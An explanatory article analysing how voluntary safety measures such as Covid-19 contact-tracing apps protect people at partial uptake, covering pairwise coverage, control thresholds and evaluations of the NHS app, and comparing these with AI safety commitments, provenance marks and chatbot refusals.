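# Safety measures that only work if most users comply voluntarily: evidence from tracing apps and AI

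## What these measures are and how a tracing app works

Some voluntary safety measures protect people only to the extent that others take part. The practical question is how well they work when only a quarter of people use them. Contact-tracing apps, which dozens of countries launched during the Covid-19 pandemic, are the best-measured case. They ran on mobile phones and warned users who had been near someone who later tested positive. A quarter is a realistic figure for these apps, since Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) observed in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* that most countries struggled to get past 20 to 25% uptake.

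Uptake is the share of a population actively using a measure. Download counts overstate it. People in England and Wales downloaded the NHS COVID-19 app onto 21 million devices, but *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) puts regular users at about 16.5 million, or 28% of the population. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter count, of people whose phones were exchanging Bluetooth signals, and gives 17 to 25%.

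A tracing app does nothing if only one phone in town has it, whereas a seat belt protects its wearer equally well however many other people wear theirs. Many measures fall between the two. Kendall (2021) points out in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, for example, that a vaccine makes its recipient less likely to catch the virus and less infectious after catching it, so it would be useful even if nobody else had it, and is more useful if others do.

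### The steps from a contact to a warning

The example in Google and Apple's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* has two strangers, Alice and Bob, who sit a few feet apart and talk for a long time. Bob has the virus and does not know it. Masel and colleagues list six things that must go right before an app can do any good here:

1. Bob has the app running when they meet. His phone sends out codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal.
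2. Alice has it running too, so her phone picks up Bob's codes and stores them.
3. The system rates the contact as risky. It estimates distance from the strength of the signal, which varies with how people hold their phones. In the Norwegian study, a risky contact meant at least 15 minutes within 2 metres.
4. Bob gets a positive test result, and gets it soon enough to matter.
5. Bob agrees to have his contacts warned, and the warnings go out quickly. This agreement is called reporting. In some countries Bob would type in a code that came with his test result.
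6. Alice, once warned, stays at home. Doing what a measure asks once it applies is compliance.

The warning comes too late to stop Bob infecting Alice, but it can stop Alice infecting somebody else, such as a grandmother without a smartphone. So the app does most for people who played no part in the exchange of codes, which is a major reason participation is hard to get.

Steps 1 and 2 make a tracing app a pairwise measure, one that works only when both people in an encounter take part. The full list also makes it a chain measure, because everyone in the sequence has to do their part, including the laboratory that processes Bob's test. Each user has fewer steps to carry out. *How To Make Digital Proximity Tracing Work* (Bonardi, Brülhart and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Swiss economists, lists four: downloading the app, carrying the phone with Bluetooth on, reacting to a warning, and reporting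 a positive test.

Most national apps used exposure notification, a system that Google and Apple developed for Android phones and iPhones and made available only to public health authorities. According to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), each phone broadcasts random codes that change every 10 to 20 minutes, and when a user tests positive and consents, the keys to that user's recent codes go onto a list. All other phones download this list at least once a day and compare it with the codes they have stored. The comparison happens on the phone, so neither the companies nor the health authority can see who met whom.

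Users had to switch the system on, could switch it off at any time, and had to consent separately before the app warned their contacts. Bonardi and colleagues argued that compulsion would not have helped much. A government can order people to install an app, but someone who resents the order can leave the phone at home, ignore a warning or not report a positive test, so pressure on one of these four actions may well weaken the other three. Singapore and India later required people to use their apps to enter or move about in public places. Adoption rose steeply, but such a rule only ensures that the app is on the phone, and the later steps still depend on the user.

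### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge a measure like this by its effect on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *R explainer* (2025), an R of 2 means that each infected person infects two more on average, and an R of 0.5 means that every two infected people produce one new infection between them. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. R doesn't measure how many people are infected, so a country's hospitals can be full even when R is below 1.

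The case for tracing apps came from an early estimate of how much different sources of infection contributed to R. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues used data from the first months of the pandemic to estimate R at about 2.0 in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (2020). They attributed 0.9 of that to people who had not yet developed symptoms, 0.8 to people with symptoms, 0.2 to contaminated surroundings and 0.1 to people who never developed symptoms.

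If everybody had stayed at home from the moment they felt ill, that would have removed the 0.8 and left 1.2, and the epidemic would have kept growing. (The split is much less certain than the total, and the figure for people with symptoms could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.) Getting below 1 therefore meant quickly reaching people who were infectious but felt fine, because on average only five days passed between one person's infection and the next person's. Health workers who interview patients and telephone their contacts can find such people, but often not in time. A phone that already holds the list of contacts can warn them almost at once.

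### Public goods and free riding

A lower R gives some protection to everybody in the area, including people who never installed the app, because there is less virus going round. The University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020) reports this point from the team that modelled a tracing app there.

Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines this as a good that one person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment, and that nobody can keep others from enjoying. Street lighting and national defence are public goods. So is a low level of infection, which the encyclopedia gives as an example.

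People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, which can stop it from being provided. Suppose two neighbours would each value a local radio station at 100, and the station costs 150 to set up. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each neighbour therefore does better by not paying, whether the other pays (100 instead of 25) or doesn't (zero instead of a loss of 50). If both reason this way, they don't get the station, even though both wanted it.

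Free riding means enjoying the protection that others provide without taking on the burden of participating. It is possible only if that protection exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the same incentives can also prevent a good from being produced at all, in which case there is a free rider problem with no free riders. This is the problem with a tracing app that hardly anyone installs.

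This only partly describes Alice's position as a user of a tracing app. Running the app is a small burden, and she may learn from it that she should put off a visit to an elderly parent, which most people would want to know. Bonardi and colleagues thought campaigns should mention this benefit instead of presenting the app as a sacrifice of privacy for the public good. Bob's position is different after he tests positive. Reporting the result does nothing for his own health, and he can telephone his friends and family himself. His report helps strangers, and he may not want some of his contacts to learn of his infection or work out whom else he has been seeing. Bonardi and colleagues call this step an almost pure social dilemma, in which a person takes on a private burden for other people's benefit. A user can therefore install the app and still be a free rider, by receiving everybody else's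 warnings and never sending one.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People often say that a tracing app needs a minimum share of users "to work". They can mean any of three things, and much of the public confusion about these apps came from mixing them up.

The control threshold is the level of participation at which a harm starts to shrink instead of grow. For an epidemic, it is the uptake that brings R down to 1. This threshold varies between countries and seasons because it depends on how fast the virus is already spreading, and so on a country's other control measures. Elmokashfi and colleagues calculated that an app would need about 40% uptake to control an epidemic with a starting R of 1.5, and 95% if R started at 2.7. They generously assumed that people with symptoms and their contacts isolate within four hours.

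An app can prevent infections even if it falls short of the control threshold. If 100 people have just caught the virus and R is 1.5, the sixth round of infection, about a month later, will produce roughly 1,140 new cases. If an app lowers R only to 1.3, the epidemic will still grow, but the sixth round will produce about 480 new cases.

The break-even level is the participation above which a measure's benefits exceed its costs. For a cheap measure, this level can be far below the control threshold. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store?* (2023) puts spending on the NHS COVID-19 app at £35 million, out of £13.5 billion for England's whole test-and-trace service. An app that costs so little does not have to prevent many infections to recover its cost.

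Besides costing money, a tracing app disrupts the lives of the people it warns. Most of them turn out not to have the virus, as with traditional contact tracing, and they may lose days of work. Unlike the cost of building the app, this disruption grows with the number of warnings, much as the benefit does. If the average warning is not worth the disruption it causes, more users will not make the app worthwhile. The Ada Lovelace Institute also raised the possibility that the app took effort away from manual tracing, but found too little evidence comparing the two to tell. The break-even level for the NHS app is probably low, but nobody has calculated it with the money, the disruption and any loss of manual tracing all included.

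The tipping point is the level of participation above which more people join of their own accord. It depends mainly on how people influence one another and hardly on the virus. Bonardi and colleagues call this mechanism snowballing. As more people use an app, it becomes more useful to each of them and refusing looks worse, so still more people join. The same process can run in reverse and leave an app stuck at low uptake. Bonardi and colleagues were not sure snowballing would be strong enough to matter, and acknowledged that people might instead weigh their own risk and install the app when cases rose.

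These levels can be far apart. An app used by a quarter of the population could be well worth its cost even if it had far too few users to stop an epidemic and was losing more every week.

The best-known number in the debate is 60%. Christophe Fraser, senior author of the Oxford report, said in April 2020 that the epidemic would stop if about 60% of the population used the app, and that lower uptake would still reduce cases and deaths. Accounts of his statement tended to leave out the second point. Fortune (2020) noted that no tracing app had exceeded the uptake of Iceland's, which 38% of the population had downloaded, and treated an Icelandic official's remark that the app "wasn't a game changer for us" as confirmation that low uptake was a problem. The researchers told Quartz that people had misunderstood the figure and that an app could slow the disease with as little as 15% of the population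 using it. In September 2020, the University of Oxford made the same point in the headline *New research shows tracing apps can save lives at all levels of uptake* (2020).

Scientific papers could also confuse readers, because two studies attached the 60% figure to different claims. *The impact of digital contact tracing on the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a separate modelling study, reports that an app's effect becomes "significant" at 60% uptake, but that bringing R below 1 with the app alone requires nearly everybody to use it. Looking back in 2023, Masel and colleagues wrote of an "odd obsession" with 60% that drew attention away from the other points at which a warning can fail.

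### Who has to volunteer in AI

Some safety measures for artificial intelligence also depend on people and firms who are free to stay out, and they fall to three groups.

Many companies that train AI models, known as developers, publish a safety framework that sets out which risks they test for and which safeguards they will apply. A developer might promise, beyond what the law requires, to hold back a model with dangerous abilities until certain protections are in place. How much this protects the public depends partly on what other developers with equally capable models do.

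Deployers, such as social media platforms, make AI systems or content made with them available to the public. An AI-made picture uploaded to a platform may carry a provenance mark, a machine-readable signal that records how the picture was made. The platform can choose whether to check for the mark and show viewers a label.

AI users are in much the same position as Bob with his test result. Someone who posts an AI-made video can tick a box to disclose that, and the people who would benefit are mostly strangers.

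## How protection grows with the share taking part

A tracing app can only help if both people in an encounter have it. Suppose a share p of the population uses the app, and users are no more likely to meet each other than to meet anyone else. The chance that both people have the app is then p × p, or p². *Digital Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, a primer for policymakers (Vaithianathan, Ryan and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of 50% uptake, at which the app covers only 25% of contacts. At 28%, the NHS app's level, both people have the app in 8% of encounters, only one has it in 40%, and neither has it in 52%.

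Because coverage grows with the square of uptake, each new user adds more coverage than the one before. Going from 20% to 30% uptake adds 5 percentage points of covered encounters, while going from 60% to 70% adds 13. If Alice has the app, it covers a larger share of her encounters than of all encounters. Her share is p, so at 28% uptake the app covers 28% of her encounters.

Traditional contact tracing doesn't have this handicap. A health worker who interviews Bob can telephone Alice whether or not she has signed up for anything, so a team that can reach half of all contacts covers half of them and not a quarter. Zhang and Britton (2022), in *Epidemic models with digital and manual contact tracing*, prove a version of this for the early phase of an outbreak. Whatever the rates of infection and testing, the share of people who must use an app to bring R down to 1 is larger than the share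 of contacts that human tracers would have to reach. (Their model has both kinds of tracing work instantly, which flatters the telephone.)

### What the Norwegian phones recorded

The p² rule gives the share of encounters in which two phones could have detected each other. Elmokashfi and colleagues could measure how often phones actually did so because Norway's first app, Smittestopp, sent their records to a central server. Over 18 days in spring 2020, the server logged more than 26 million contacts between 545,354 phones, which belonged to 12.5% of the country's adults.

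A log of detected contacts doesn't directly show the missed ones, but the researchers could estimate how many were missed because both phones had a chance to record each encounter. If Bob's phone recorded 54% of the encounters that Alice's phone recorded, then Bob's phone probably detects about 54% of encounters in general, provided that one phone's success does not affect the other's. The researchers estimated detection rates of 54% for an iPhone detecting another iPhone, 53% between an iPhone and an Android phone in either direction, and 74% for an Android phone detecting another Android phone.

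The server pooled both phones' records, so it missed a contact only when both phones did. If each iPhone misses 46% of encounters, two iPhones both miss 21% (46% × 46%) and detect the other 79%. Two Android phones detect 93%, and the average for a population split evenly between the two systems is about 80%. Multiplying that average by p², the share of encounters in which both people use the app, gives the share of all encounters detected, which is about 6% at 28% uptake, 13% at 40% and 29% at 60%.

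An 80% detection rate may be too high for the exposure notification apps that most countries adopted. These apps have no server to pool the records, so Alice's own phone must have picked up Bob's codes. Elmokashfi and colleagues expected such apps to do at least as well, based on limited experiments. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* (Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues, 2023) found a lower rate among students in Leuven. Of 40 close contacts who used the app and whose infected friend had used it to report a positive test, only 17 (43%) had received a warning. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 59%, which is still well below 80%.

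An app that traces only a small share of contacts can still be useful if no other method would find them. At least 11% of the risky contacts in the Norwegian data were between people who appeared to be strangers, and an infected person cannot name a stranger to a health worker. Elmokashfi and colleagues calculated that if strangers made up 25 to 35% of contacts, and human tracers found everybody else, an app with 60% uptake would add 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points to the share of contacts traced. The app would need 80 to 90% uptake to match human tracers by itself.

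### A formula for the control threshold

The pairwise rule leads to a simple estimate of the control threshold. Let a be the share of covered transmissions that the app stops from going any further. Of the R people whom an average infected person infects, R × a × p² get a warning in time and infect nobody. The rest, R × (1 − ap²), carry on spreading the virus. The epidemic stops growing when that number equals 1, and solving for p gives the threshold:

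p* = √((1 − 1/R) / a)

The term 1 − 1/R is the share of transmissions that must be prevented, which is a third when R is 1.5. Dividing by a allows for the app's failures, and the square root undoes the squaring. If phones detect contacts as well as the Norwegian ones did and every later step works perfectly, a is 0.8 and the threshold is 46% for an R of 1.2, 65% for 1.5 and 89% for 2.7.

If a is too low, no level of uptake is enough. Since p* cannot be more than 100%, a must be at least 1 − 1/R, or 63% for an R of 2.7. In Leuven, 49% of infected app users reported their result, and 43% of the contacts who should then have received a warning did. That puts a at 21% at most, and lower if some of the warned students did not stay at home. Even on every phone in the country, an app like that could control an epidemic only if R started below about 1.27.

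The next table repeats the earlier example (100 new infections, a starting R of 1.5 and a = 0.8) for several levels of uptake.

| Uptake | Encounters where both have the app | Encounters detected | R with the app | New cases in the sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 4% | 3% | 1.45 | 940 |
| 28% | 8% | 6% | 1.41 | 770 |
| 40% | 16% | 13% | 1.31 | 500 |
| 60% | 36% | 29% | 1.07 | 150 |
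| 80% | 64% | 51% | 0.73 | 15 |

At 28% uptake, the app reduces R by only 6%, but the reduction repeats in every round of infection, and by the sixth there are about a third fewer new cases. This compounding helps explain how an app that covers so few encounters could cut cases by the 14% or 25% that Kendall (2026) gives for the NHS app's first three months.

The toy formula is too optimistic, even for an app that works perfectly, because it assumes that the people still spreading the virus are as likely to use the app as anyone else. They are less likely to, because the app has already stopped users who caught the virus from other users from passing it on. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (Rizi, Faqeeh and colleagues, 2021) tracks users and non-users separately. With a perfect app and an R of 1.5, the toy formula gives a threshold of 58%, while the paper's equations give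 67%. At 67%, two-thirds of the population use the app but only half of the remaining spreaders do, so the app covers a third of transmissions (half of two-thirds), which is the share it has to stop.

The model in the Norwegian study is more realistic again, and its results sit on both sides of the toy formula's:

| Starting R | Toy formula, a = 0.8 | Equations of Rizi and colleagues, same success rate | Model of Elmokashfi and colleagues |
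|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 72% | about 40% |
| 2.7 | 89% | 94% | 95% |

Elmokashfi and colleagues fed their quadratic curve into the epidemic model of Ferretti and colleagues, in which people with symptoms isolate whether or not they have the app. That makes the app's task easier. If 40% of transmission comes from people with symptoms, as Ferretti and colleagues estimated, and isolation prevents 70% of it, then an R of 1.5 is down to about 1.08 before the app does anything. The toy formula then asks for only 30% uptake. (The Norwegian article gives the 70% in its text but 90% in a figure caption. On this rough reckoning 90% would bring R below 1 with no app at all, so 70% fits the published result better.)

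Other assumptions in the model make R harder to reduce. Isolation and quarantine start four hours late, and 10% of infections come from contaminated surroundings, which an app can't trace. The benefit of isolating the sick outweighs these effects when R starts at 1.5, but not when it starts at 2.7. The 40% figure is therefore the uptake an app needs when sick people are also isolated quickly and widely. With 40% uptake but without that isolation, R would still be about 1.3.

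Published thresholds vary widely for similar reasons. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues, 2021) collects modelling results that range from 30% uptake for a moderately spreading epidemic to 90 or 95% for a return to normal life without distancing. *Digital Herd Immunity and COVID-19* (Bulchandani, Shivam and colleagues, 2020) reports thresholds of 75 to 95% from a single model with R at 3, depending on how many infected people never show symptoms. A threshold means very little without its starting R and accompanying measures, and the most quoted one has been repeated without either.

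### Where the 60% figure came from

The 60% figure comes from *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020), a report dated 16 April 2020 for NHSX, the British health service's technology unit. Hinch, Probert and colleagues simulated a city of a million people who lived in households, went to work or school, and met strangers at random. About 70% of them had smartphones. The epidemic died down when 80% of the smartphone owners used the app, which is 56% of the population. The University of Oxford's announcement on the same day gave this as "approximately 60%".

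R in the simulation started at 3 to 3.4, a level at which the toy formula gives a required uptake of more than 90%. In the simulated city, 56% was enough because many other measures were also in place. A 35-day lockdown had just ended, and people over 70 stayed shielded afterwards. When somebody fell ill, there was an 80% chance that the whole household would isolate, whether or not they used the app. Everybody who received a warning quarantined, and only 2% a day gave up early. Under the faster growth rates, the household members of each warned contact had to quarantine as well.

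The simulated app also sent out warnings as soon as a user reported symptoms. When Hinch and colleagues simulated waiting for a positive test instead, with results back within 24 hours, there were more cases and more deaths. Many of the apps that countries later launched did wait for a positive test. The 56% threshold for control therefore assumed a faster system than most people ever had, used alongside other measures.

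The press was already treating 60% as a required minimum. On 16 April 2020, The Economist reported that a sixth of Singapore's population had downloaded the national app, "barely a quarter of the 60%" that epidemiologists thought necessary (the article is on the Council of Europe's website). It asked what hope there was for America if Iceland could not reach "the required 60% download rate". The article counted downloads, although the 60% figure referred to active use.

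The Oxford team, which kept correcting this misreading, later estimated that an app used by 15% of Washington State's population would reduce infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%. Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) cited the team's model to health agencies planning their own apps.

The simulations showed more benefit at low uptake than the researchers had expected. Fraser told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in jmason (2020), *Links for 2020-06-06*, that with 10% uptake the chance of detecting a contact is "10% of 10%, which is 1%—a tiny fraction", yet the simulations had still shown a benefit, and his team was still working out why. The April report gives part of the explanation. Deaths in the simulation fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose, which Hinch and colleagues attribute to two non-linear effects that work in opposite directions. The share of contacts detected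 rises with the square of uptake, slowly at first, while the size of an epidemic responds non-linearly to R. Compounding has a similar effect in the table above, where the fall in sixth-round cases between 0% and 60% uptake is far closer to a straight line than the p² column is.

### When users cluster

People do not mix evenly, and app users tend to know other app users. In a town of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the app, the app would cover 4% of encounters if everyone mixed evenly. If 100 of the townspeople were students and 80 of them had the app, the other 900 people would include 120 users. If students met only students and the rest met only each other, the app would cover 64% of encounters among students and just under 2% among everyone else. Across the whole town, it would cover 8% of encounters, twice the share under even mixing with the same number of users.

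The extra protection goes almost entirely to the students. With R at 1.5 and a at 0.8, an outbreak on campus would shrink (R falls to 0.73), while one in the rest of the town would grow nearly as fast as without the app (R falls only to 1.48). Students are less protected if they mix with the rest of the town. If half of their encounters are with other townspeople, the app covers 37% of their encounters instead of 64%.

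Rizi and colleagues calculated how much clustering helps a population as a whole. Each level of uptake has a best amount of clustering, and going beyond it does harm because non-users who meet only one another can sustain an epidemic by themselves. The opposite pattern, in which users mostly meet non-users, is always worse than even mixing. By their formula, the best case at 20% uptake is for users to have 53% of their contacts with other users. This only slightly raises the highest starting R that a perfect app can contain, from about 1.04 under even mixing to about 1.06. Clustering is a good reason to promote an app hard on one campus or in one workplace, but it will not make a national app with few users effective.

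Vaithianathan and colleagues call a tracing app a local public good because its value to a user depends on how many of their own colleagues and friends have it. People can therefore have a reason to join even when national uptake is low, since uptake in their workplace can still be high.

There is evidence that app use clusters by community. In Leuven, 46% of infected students used the Belgian app, although Kahnbach and colleagues had counted downloads equal to only 19% of Belgium's population. There was no sign of clustering within the student body, where 45% of the contacts of app-using cases had the app, about the same share as among cases in general. Masel and colleagues expected clustering to make tracing apps somewhat more effective than simple multiplication implies, but the Leuven data suggest that this correction can be negligible when uptake is measured within the relevant community.

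Uneven uptake can also reduce an app's protection, if the people who catch and spread the virus are the ones who don't use it. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*, a study of 29,766 people in the Amsterdam region who tested positive, found that 16% of them used the Dutch app, when downloads equalled about 26% of the national population. People with more than eight close contacts were less likely to use it. Some of the gap must come from people who downloaded the app and then stopped using it. Taken at face value, though, the lower figure reduces the share of encounters covered from 7% to under 3%. Rizi and colleagues found that an app does far more good if the people with the most contacts get it first, roughly the reverse of what happened in Amsterdam.

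### Linear, chain and weakest-link measures

Other safety measures respond to participation differently. In the simplest case, protection grows linearly, so each participant adds the same amount regardless of what the others do. Seat belts work this way. Manual contact tracing roughly does too, since reaching 40% of contacts gives about 40% of the protection of reaching them all.

In a chain measure, the success rates of all the steps multiply. Masel and colleagues calculated the effect for the six steps between Bob's infection and Alice's staying at home. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the app lowers R by 26%. If each succeeds 40% of the time, which they call "still-respectable", it lowers R by 0.4%. Geenen and colleagues measured four rates in Leuven: 46% of cases had the app, 49% of those reported, 45% of contacts had the app, and 43% of those got the warning. Multiplying these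 rates, they found that only 4.3% of exposed contacts received a warning. Doubling any one of the rates would still leave that share under 9%.

A weakest-link measure fails if any one party fails. Suppose ten AI developers promise to withhold a dangerous capability, and each is 95% likely to keep its promise. The chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten do, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to keep its promise.

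| Participation, or success rate per step | Linear | Pairwise | Six-step chain | All of ten parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 26% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 60% |

The last column gives the probability that the measure works at all, whereas the other columns give the share of cases in which it works. The multiplication assumes that the ten developers decide independently. If they keep or break their promises for the same reasons, such as pressure from the same competitors, the chance that all ten comply is higher than 60%, but if one breaks its promise, several others probably will too.

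### Which shape fits which AI measure

For AI, how protection grows with adoption depends on the harm as much as on the safeguard. A company that trains its chatbot to direct suicidal users to a helpline protects its own users, whatever its rivals do. If companies serving 40% of users adopt the practice, about 40% of users benefit, so protection grows linearly. Refusing to help build a weapon works differently, because a person determined to build one will try other chatbots. Refusals by nine companies out of ten may delay that person by only a few minutes. The same sort of safeguard therefore becomes a weakest-link measure when someone is looking for a chatbot without it. Tracing apps never faced this problem, because a virus does not seek out people without the app.

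Safety frameworks contain promises of both kinds. A promise to test models before release covers that developer's own models, so coverage grows in proportion to the models tested. A promise to hold back a model with dangerous abilities is closer to weakest-link, because one release by any developer could make those abilities public. Its protection therefore depends on how many developers can build such a model. If each is 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all do is 86% with three developers and about 60% with ten. These figures leave out the benefit of delay. If the leading developers hold back and a slower one doesn't, the public still gains the time the slower one needs to catch up, which may be enough to prepare defences.

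A provenance mark informs a viewer only if the image generator writes it, editing software preserves it, the platform checks for it and shows a label, and the viewer notices the label. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 41% of the time. At 40% per step, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. An audit that uploads marked pictures and counts the labels measures the later steps directly, but it covers only people who post in good faith. A forger needs only one generator that writes no mark, or one tool that strips it.

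Pairwise measures are less common among AI firms, but an arrangement to warn one another about newly discovered attacks would be one, since it needs one firm to send the warning and another to receive it. If four out of ten firms join, they make up 12 of the 90 possible sender-and-receiver pairs, or 13%. That figure could be badly misleading because it doesn't account for how many users each firm serves or how open each is to attack. Four firms that serve nearly all users would cover far more than 13% of them. Even then, the warnings may miss the main danger if the firm most open to attack stays out.

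This is one reason nobody can read an AI measure's protection off the tracing curve. Assuming that everyone mixes evenly is a tolerable simplification for millions of people who pass each other in shops and trains, but not for a handful of firms of very different sizes. Another reason is that the curve depends on a, the success rate in covered cases. Elmokashfi and colleagues could estimate the largest part of a because every encounter left two phones to check against each other, but there is no second record to check when a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability.

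A tracing app that 15% of people use can be worthwhile because each infection it prevents also prevents the infections that would have followed. Some AI harms spread from person to person too, such as a faked video that viewers pass on, and stopping one early would prevent later viewings. But if a harm does not spread, a measure that covers 6% of cases prevents about 6% of them, and that share does not grow over time.

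## What tracing apps achieved at the uptake they reached

In England and Wales, about a quarter of the population used the tracing app, which seems to have prevented between an eighth and a quarter of the Covid-19 cases that would otherwise have occurred in its first three months. In New South Wales, 22% of infected people had the Australian app. Over six months it identified 17 contacts whom health workers had missed, none of whom became a case. The results differed partly because of the apps themselves and partly because of how well each place was already finding contacts without one.

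### Two estimates for England and Wales

Wymant and colleagues studied the NHS COVID-19 app from its launch on 24 September 2020 to the end of the year. About 560,000 users tested positive in that time, and roughly 400,000 of them agreed to have their contacts warned. The app sent 1.7 million warnings, just over four for each person who agreed.

The researchers first checked whether the warnings were reaching the right people by estimating the secondary attack rate, here the share of warned people who went on to test positive. The app's records did not link a phone's data from one day to the next, so the researchers could not follow individual users. Instead, they looked for the attack rate that best explained how many recently warned users tested positive each day, and found it was 6%. This was close to the 6.9% among close contacts whom human tracers had reached.

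They then estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. The modelling estimate multiplies five quantities:

1. the number of warnings
2. the share of warned people who were infected
3. the share of their onward infections that was still preventable when the warning arrived
4. how well they quarantined
5. the number of further cases that would have followed from each of them

At a 6% attack rate, 1.7 million warnings reach about 102,000 infected people. Wymant and colleagues assumed that 45.5% of warned people quarantined perfectly and another 31% quarantined half as effectively. That is equivalent to 61% quarantining perfectly, or about 62,000 infected people staying at home. The central estimate is 284,000 cases averted, so each of those 62,000 must have prevented about 4.6 cases on average, counting the whole chain of infections that would have followed.

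The quarantine figure is the least certain of the five. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while another survey found adherence above 80%. The estimate multiplies the five figures together, so halving this one halves the result. The researchers' range for the result is 108,000 to 450,000.

The statistical estimate compares cases in places with different uptake, without using the warnings or any assumption about quarantine. Uptake varied across the 338 local authorities of England and Wales, with the middle half between 24% and 32%. The app was more popular in rural and richer places, which would bias a simple comparison of high-uptake and low-uptake areas. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared each authority only with bordering authorities that had similar case rates before the launch, and adjusted for the remaining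 differences in rurality, income and poverty. Among these matched neighbours, each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases. An authority with 30% uptake would be expected to have about 11% fewer cases than a matched neighbour with 25%. Across the two countries, this adds up to 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period. The app therefore prevented 13% of the cases that would otherwise have happened by the modelling estimate, and 24% by the statistical one. The two methods give estimates of 4,200 and 8,700 deaths prevented, respectively.

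### Ruling out other explanations

Nobody assigned the app to some areas and withheld it from others, so people in high-uptake areas may simply have been more careful. Wymant and colleagues ran a placebo test for this, checking whether an area's later app use was associated with its case numbers before the app existed. The app cannot have caused such a link, which must come from something else, such as local habits of distancing or wearing masks.

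They found one, but it disappeared when they compared only areas with similar case rates before the launch, so they built that restriction into the main analysis. This is good evidence that the matching removed differences that already existed in the summer of 2020, but weaker evidence about differences that arose later. That autumn, the government introduced local restrictions and then a short national lockdown, and the more infectious Alpha variant spread across the country.

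A change to the app's settings gives another check. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) call it an unintended experiment in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. On 29 October 2020 a new version lowered the app's risk threshold for warnings, and warnings per infected user rose 2.9-fold. The modelling estimate of the app's effect rose 2.8-fold, which was largely expected because the number of warnings is one of the factors multiplied to produce it. But the comparison of neighbours, which doesn't use the number of warnings, also showed a 2.4-fold rise. General carefulness doesn't easily explain this rise, since people who were careful in November had presumably been careful in October too.

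That ratio is uncertain. The statistical estimate for October alone ranges from almost no reduction to 2.1% fewer cases per percentage point of uptake. In one alternative analysis, which grouped English authorities into clusters, areas with more app users had slightly more cases in October. The app is unlikely to have caused that, so some confounding probably remained, at least in that analysis.

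Wymant and colleagues think the true figure most likely lies between their two estimates. The statistical estimate is too high if some confounding remains. The modelling estimate counts only the effect of warnings, so it is too low if users also kept their distance from others because they knew the app was monitoring it. Several of the researchers had worked on the app or advised the government on it, and the health department that ran the app helped fund the study.

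### No threshold in the data

To turn the statistical estimate of 2.3% per point into a national total, Wymant and colleagues had to choose a level of uptake to count from. They chose 15%, assuming that uptake below that brought negligible benefit, and noted that this would not hold where users cluster in particular communities. Because the 15% was assumed, the estimate is not evidence that an app needs that much uptake to work.

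The estimate of cases averted depends heavily on whether the app's effect is counted from zero uptake or only from 15% upwards. A rough calculation using the national average uptake of 28% implies about 35% more cases without the app when counting from 15%, or about 600,000 cases averted. Counting from zero implies 90% more, or some 1.7 million averted.

Under the pairwise rule, starting at 15% seems a reasonable choice. If the benefit grows with the square of uptake, its graph is a curve that starts flat and gets steeper. The tangent to that curve at 28% uptake reaches zero at half that level, 14%, so a straight line that starts at 15% gives nearly the same total as a curve that starts at zero. On the curve, however, 15% uptake would still have cut cases by about 9%.

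Wymant and colleagues also fit a quadratic curve through zero, and its results were very similar to those of the straight line. This is to be expected because the areas had such similar uptake. Between 24% and 32% uptake, the curve stays within about 2% of a straight line. These data therefore can't show whether an app with 10% uptake does some good or none, or whether the benefit rises sharply at some higher level.

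Projections to higher uptake have the same problem. Wymant and colleagues estimated that 20 percentage points more uptake everywhere would have reduced cases in November and December by a further 24% on the modelling approach, or 41.5% on the statistical one. They estimated that getting test results back a day sooner would have reduced cases by less than 4%. But 20 more points would have raised uptake to about 48%, and only a tenth of authorities had more than 36%. The 41.5% estimate assumes that a linear relationship continues well beyond the levels of uptake in the data. If the benefit instead grows with the square of uptake, the same data imply a reduction of about half.

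### The first full year

Uptake may also have been lower than 28%. Until mid-December 2020, some of the daily reports that phones sent to the app's server went missing and others arrived twice. Kendall and colleagues report that after an update, the count settled at about 13.5 million active users, or 23% of the population. The share of users with contact tracing switched on ranged from 71% to 88% over the year, so between 9.6 and 11.9 million of the 13.5 million, or 16 to 20% of the population, could exchange codes with other phones. If the autumn figures were similar, the app achieved its results with less than 28% of the population taking part.

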